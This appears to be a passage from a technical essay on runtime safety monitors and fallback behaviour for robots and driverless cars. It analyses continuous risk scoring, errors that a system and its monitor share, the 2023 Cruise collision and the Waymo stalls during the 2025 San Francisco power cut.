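All these monitors end in a yes-or-no decision. In *CRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead score each object or person near a robot from 0 to 1. Their method, Continuous Risk Assessment, measures danger rather than unfamiliarity, so an ordinary pan of boiling water can score higher than a strange but harmless sculpture.

The robot uses a camera and lidar to estimate four kinds of risk. Kinetic risk depends on an object's estimated mass and relative speed, and potential risk on its mass and height. Contact risk depends on how sharp it looks, and thermal risk on visible steam, smoke or flames. For each kind, the software multiplies the severity by an interaction score, which is high if the object is likely to come close to the robot's route. It then combines the four results r₁ to r₄:

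φ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄)

If the robot has no usable evidence about one kind of risk, it uses a default value of 0.25. An object with no usable evidence for any of the four kinds of risk therefore scores 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68, and only good evidence of low risk can bring the score close to zero. This default is sensible because missing evidence makes the robot more careful.

The score feeds into a safety filter, which adjusts the robot's commands to keep it away from obstacles. The filter pushes the robot away from an object with a strength of 0.5 + 1.2φ, which is 1.32 for the unknown object. A false alarm therefore causes a slightly wider detour instead of an emergency stop, and the designers don't need to choose a single threshold between safe and dangerous.

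Zheng and colleagues tested the navigation in a simulated restaurant. The robot made a wider detour around a person carrying a steaming pot than it did with an earlier filter that accounted only for the person. It also avoided a shallow hole that it fell into with the earlier filter. The researchers had tilted the lidar 17 degrees downward so that it could detect the bottom of the hole. In a separate test on photographs, sharp objects scored 0.71 on average and blunt ones 0.58.

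When the robot passed a stationary object at 0.8 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, its kinetic energy was 16 times as high, but the average score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463. Such a small increase may be reasonable at walking pace, but a car would need a different scale. In the restaurant, the software found steam by comparing the image with one that had no steam in it, which a real robot couldn't do. The experiments show that graded caution can work in a controlled setting, but the paper reports no error rates or processing times.

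The four kinds of risk also limit which hazards the robot assesses. A live electric cable on the floor can be light, low, blunt and cold, so a robot that measures all of this accurately will still give the cable a low score.

### When the monitor misses the same hazard

The cable is an example of the main objection to runtime monitors. Somebody chose the monitor's sensors, stored scenes and categories, so it has blind spots of its own, and they may coincide with those of the system it watches. What matters is

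P(both fail) = P(system fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the system fails)

Suppose a car mishandles one hazard in 1,000, and its monitor misses 5% of hazards overall. If the errors are independent, both fail on one hazard in 20,000. But the monitor may be more likely to miss the hazards that the car mishandles. If it misses half of those, both fail on one hazard in 2,000, even though the monitor's overall miss rate is still about 5%.

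The usual way to make a monitor more independent is to give it different sensors, training data or methods. The 2024 driving test offers some support for this, because monitors built on the car's own object detector caught only 40% of anomalies and most of the separate models did much better. However, the separate models also used different scoring methods, and those that worked from text were given correct object lists, so independence can't explain the whole difference.

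Other evidence points the opposite way. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) compared monitors on 600 attempts at robot tasks, and those that read the watched model's internal activity performed best. This resembles the finding that NVIDIA's driving model contained information about an obstacle but still planned a path into it. A monitor with access to the model's internal activity can use information that the model neglected, but it can't recover information that never reached the model. It is therefore better suited to hazards that the model represents but that influence its action too little than to hazards that the sensors missed.

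In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence of shared errors. They examined 150 cases in which the same NVIDIA model wrote out its reasoning and planned a path, and checked whether the two matched. In a third of the cases, the reasoning was unreliable, usually because it relied on something the images didn't support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. A path based on that mistake would still pass the check because it would match the reasoning.

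Among the 100 cases with reliable reasoning, nine paths were unsafe, and two of those matched the reasoning, so the check would miss them. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, five matched. Comparing a model's reasoning with its path can therefore reveal many dangerous plans, but even a perfect comparison would miss a sizeable minority.

Adejumo and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how independent two monitors' errors can be when both use the same model. The one-step monitor misjudged 60 of the 235 clips, and the variant of the two-step monitor misjudged 42. If the errors were independent, both monitors would misjudge about 11 of the same clips (60 × 42/235), but the published figures imply that they shared 16. Changing the question therefore made the errors quite different, though probably not independent. However, half of the two-step monitor's errors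 came from one group of scenes with murals, so a fleet that often encountered murals would get much worse results than the average suggests.

Using two monitors also increases false alarms. If each misses 10% of hazards and raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes, and their errors are independent, a car that reacts to either will miss 1% of hazards but raise false alarms on nearly 10% of ordinary scenes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for robot tasks. One of its monitors checked whether the robot's planned actions were consistent over time, and the other used a vision-language model to check progress. Together they caught every failure in the test, but false alarms rose to 13%.

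Combining sensors helps only if their weaknesses differ. A camera can correct lidar errors caused by steam, but neither can measure the depth of muddy floodwater. A water-level sensor in the underpass could, but someone would have to anticipate flooding to install one.

A company could directly measure how often its monitor misses the car's mistakes by running the monitor on recordings of them. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1%, the company would need about 300 independent mistakes with no misses. Collecting that many would take longer for a safer car, because it makes fewer mistakes.

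## When the fallback is the hazard: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco power cut of 2025

An alarm helps only if the car has a fallback that is safer than driving on. The fallback should end in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option. In San Francisco, a driverless car badly injured a woman in 2023 by pulling over, and a driverless fleet blocked streets in 2025 by stopping to wait for advice.

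### What each fallback assumes

A driverless car usually has three fallback options. Stopping in its lane requires little more than working brakes, but is safe only if the traffic behind can stop or go around and nobody urgently needs the lane. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but is safe only if it can still steer, there is free space at the edge of the road, and moving won't hurt anyone. Asking for remote assistance is safe only if the radio link works, somebody is free to answer, and the situation won't get worse in the meantime.

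Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked some of its fallbacks by how much of the car still worked. The ranking appears in an analysis of the 2023 collision by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. A car with a minor malfunction finished its trip or its shift. If a fault put its ability to drive at risk, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as intersections. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

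This order makes sense for breakdowns, since an impaired car should attempt less, but it is based only on the car's own condition. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street side by side, with the Nissan on the left. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them in a crosswalk, against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The table combines times from Exponent's analysis and Koopman's merged timeline.

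| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her without braking; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and detects her only intermittently from then on |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
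| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right for an obstacle it hasn't identified |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | It detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's path, but not whether they would collide with each other. It therefore did not consider the collision in the next lane until the woman landed in front of the car.

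Exponent calculated that to avoid her, the car had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was the moment she landed. A car that reacted only to her landing would therefore have had to brake instantly, while one that reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had 2.1 seconds more. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. Its conclusion about human drivers is more convincing, because they typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

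### How the car chose to pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response, such as an emergency stop or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulled over. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognise the woman did not affect this choice.

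The software got the woman's position wrong. It located an impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, rated it as less severe, and made the car pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled in the car's map, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

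| Information available | What the software did with it |
|---|---|
| Track of a pedestrian hit by a car in the next lane | Lost the track before the impact |
| Lidar view of one raised leg | Used it to place the impact at the side |
| Map of the lane | Used it, with the wrong label |
| Left side camera, with her feet and lower legs in view until the car came to rest | Detected her legs briefly, but never classified or tracked them |
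| Wheel speeds, which changed as her body resisted the car | Treated the change as a malfunction and stopped the car |
| Remote assistance staff's view of the scene | Did not wait for it |

Cruise redacted much of the analysis before publishing it, so the software may have used other information as well.

A false detection of a sensor failure probably saved the woman from worse injuries. According to Luu, who published notes on the report by Cruise's outside lawyers, the car's fallback for a side collision could have moved it as much as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning on her leg, which the software registered as a failed wheel-speed sensor, and this triggered a separate fallback meant for a broken sensor.

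Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear the bumps, but the car had already been pulling over for about three seconds. The link was more useful a few minutes later, when rescuers used it to ask the staff to keep the car still.

Pulling over after a collision is often reasonable. Most minor collisions with another car leave nobody underneath, and a car that stays stopped in its lane can cause a second crash. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may also have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

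Even so, the software could have avoided this mistake without recognising a leg. It had hit something it treated as a possible person and then had no reliable position for it. An object that disappears at the front bumper may well be under the car. Cruise's software, like Uber's in Tempe, lost the history that would have made the danger clearer.

In its first briefings to regulators, Cruise did not point out that the car had dragged the woman, and California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later.

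### The recall of 950 cars

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 automated driving systems. It describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after some collisions when the car should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October.

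The report doesn't explain how the new version makes this decision. A version that stays still after hitting anything that might be a pedestrian would be more dependable than one that only got better at recognising people lying in front of the bumper, which might still move after trapping a cyclist who had fallen under the car from the side.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That risk is small for a single car, but a fleet of 950 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

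NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation in January, shows how narrow the remedy was. NHTSA had investigated whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The data it analysed included 2,759 reports, 1,113 of which involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these conflicts were collisions, and three people were injured. The recall changed what a car does after a collision, but not how it behaves when another vehicle hits somebody a few feet away. Cruise had gone out of business by the time the case closed, so nobody will learn how well the new software would have worked over millions of miles.

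### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and the outage disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the San Francisco power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but they also sent so many requests that staff fell behind. Some lights had been out since about noon, and requests rose far above normal at around 5 p.m.

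Videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). That is roughly one for every four or five of the 7,000 dark-signal crossings, although some of the cars may have stopped elsewhere. The crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but not how long they blocked the road first.

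Video played at a city hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymos. In comments to the state's utilities regulator, San Francisco cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, along with long waits for 911 dispatchers. Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders. Its representative declined to tell officials how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

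Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. This is plausible, since human drivers were stuck too, but without the missing figures nobody outside the company can estimate how much its cars added to the gridlock. Waymo eventually paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

### Why a safe response failed for the fleet

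If one car waits a minute at a dark intersection, it does little harm. The trouble starts when hundreds of cars need the same few people. Suppose a fleet has N cars, each of which drives for an average of T minutes between an answer and its next request, and the staff can answer μ requests per minute. If the cars send more requests than the staff can handle, the average wait settles at about

W = N/μ − T

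In an invented example, 800 cars share a staff who can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, and the cars hardly wait. In a power cut, each car requests help after every five minutes of driving. The staff can then answer each car only once every 800/40 = 20 minutes on average, so the car drives for five minutes and waits for 15. At any moment, 40 × 15 = 600 of the 800 cars are standing still.

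| Change during the power cut | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 minutes | 600 |
| Twice as many staff | 5 minutes | 400 |
| Half as many cars on the road | 5 minutes | 200 |
| Cars drive twice as long between requests | 10 minutes | 400 |

Taking half the cars off the road shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff does, and leaves half as many cars blocking the streets. It is also faster than hiring people, provided the cars can still reach somewhere to park. In this example, Waymo was right to pause its service, but pausing would have helped more before the queue formed.

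The real situation was worse than this model in at least one way. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. An answer doesn't free a car if the car in front is still waiting for one, so staff may have to release the cars in a particular order, which they can't do with a system that treats each request separately.

A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days will also underestimate the risk. If each of 1,000 cars independently needs help 1% of the time, about ten will need it at any given moment, and more than 25 almost never will. A power cut gives them all the same problem and can weaken the phone network they use to ask for help. San Francisco officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping and impeding traffic before Waymo's commercial approval in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California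 Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Those cases were a warning, but they were spread over several months, so they didn't show what happens when hundreds of cars stop in one evening.

Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. One message to the fleet can then replace separate requests from hundreds of cars. This should work well in another power cut, but it also removes some human checks. Police were directing traffic at some intersections during the outage, and Waymo's recall of November 2026 showed that its cars could mishandle an officer's directions. If every car receives the same instruction to cross decisively, they may all make the same mistake.

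The remedy is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake could bring down the phone network and cover the kerbs with rubble, leaving cars unable to get advice or pull over. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. This is reasonable, and a company could provide part of that proof by running a drill that cuts the link to a group of test cars.

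### Stopping in place or pulling over

The best fallback can be the opposite in different situations.

| Situation | Stop in the lane | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| A person is under the car | Best: rescuers need the car to stay still | Drags the person |
| The car is in a live freeway lane | Traffic may hit it from behind | Best if there is a clear shoulder and the car can steer |
| A fire engine needs the road | Blocks the engine | Best if there is space at the kerb |

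On a freeway, even an attentive driver may be unable to avoid a stopped car. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 m/s at night first notices the stopped car from 100 m away and takes 2.5 seconds to respond. Only 25 m remain when the brakes act, and braking at 6 m/s², the driver still hits the car at about 24.5 m/s (88 km/h). The driver's own car may not brake automatically either if its radar software discards stationary objects.

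On a fire route, a robotaxi may be unable to pull over because other cars, including other robotaxis, already fill the kerb. It then has to drive on to the next free space, even if that means crossing a dark intersection without an answer from remote staff. Requesting advice and waiting is a good response when a person is under the car, as long as the car stays still, but it is a poor one in a freeway lane and can delay a fire engine.

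### Choosing a fallback by context

A fallback chosen to suit the situation can also fail, as it did in the Cruise collision. Cruise's software selected its response based on the type of object, the point of impact and the lane, and it selected the wrong one because some of that information was wrong.

The earlier rule for leaving things out can be adapted to this choice. After a collision, a car should stay still while somebody checks the scene if

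p × H > t × r × G

where p is the chance that a person is under the car, H is the harm that moving would do to them, t is the length of the wait in seconds, r is the chance per second that another vehicle hits the stopped car, and G is the harm from that crash. To keep the example simple, assume H and G are equal and a check takes 20 seconds. If r is one in 100,000 on a slow city street, the car should wait whenever p is above one in 5,000. If r is one in 2,000 in a freeway lane, it should wait only if p is above one in 100.

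These rates are invented, but they support Koopman's advice to wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision in a city. He also recommends that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath the car. That advice is harder to accept on a freeway, where the object it hit is more likely to be debris and each second in the lane puts the passengers at risk.

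The rule works only if the estimate of p is good. If Cruise's software had used the rule, the apparent side impact would probably have produced a low estimate, and the car would still have pulled over. To choose a fallback by context, designers must again decide which variables are relevant, and the car must measure them when its view may be blocked and its tracking unreliable.

As in Continuous Risk Assessment, missing information can be a reason for caution. If a car has hit something other than a vehicle and can't locate it, p should go up. This would cause more false alarms, since a car that has hit a traffic cone may also stand in the road until a person has checked. After an earthquake, hundreds of cars could hit debris and form the same kind of queue as in the power cut.

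A car's sensors also can't detect some of the relevant facts, such as which street a fire engine is about to use and how many other robotaxis are waiting there. The company and the city have to supply these. California's emergency messages, which direct fleets away from an area, can provide some of them if the network still works.

How long a car should wait for staff to help depends on how much harm it could do by moving. Cruise's car should have waited, whereas many of Waymo's cars waited too long. At a dark signal, a car could wait for a set time and then cross slowly when its turn comes. If someone may be underneath the car, it should stay still until staff respond, and they should answer its request before all the others. If only one request in 100 is of this kind, they could answer it almost immediately even with hundreds of cars in the queue. However, the car has to label its request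 correctly, and Cruise's software had recorded the collision as a less severe side impact.
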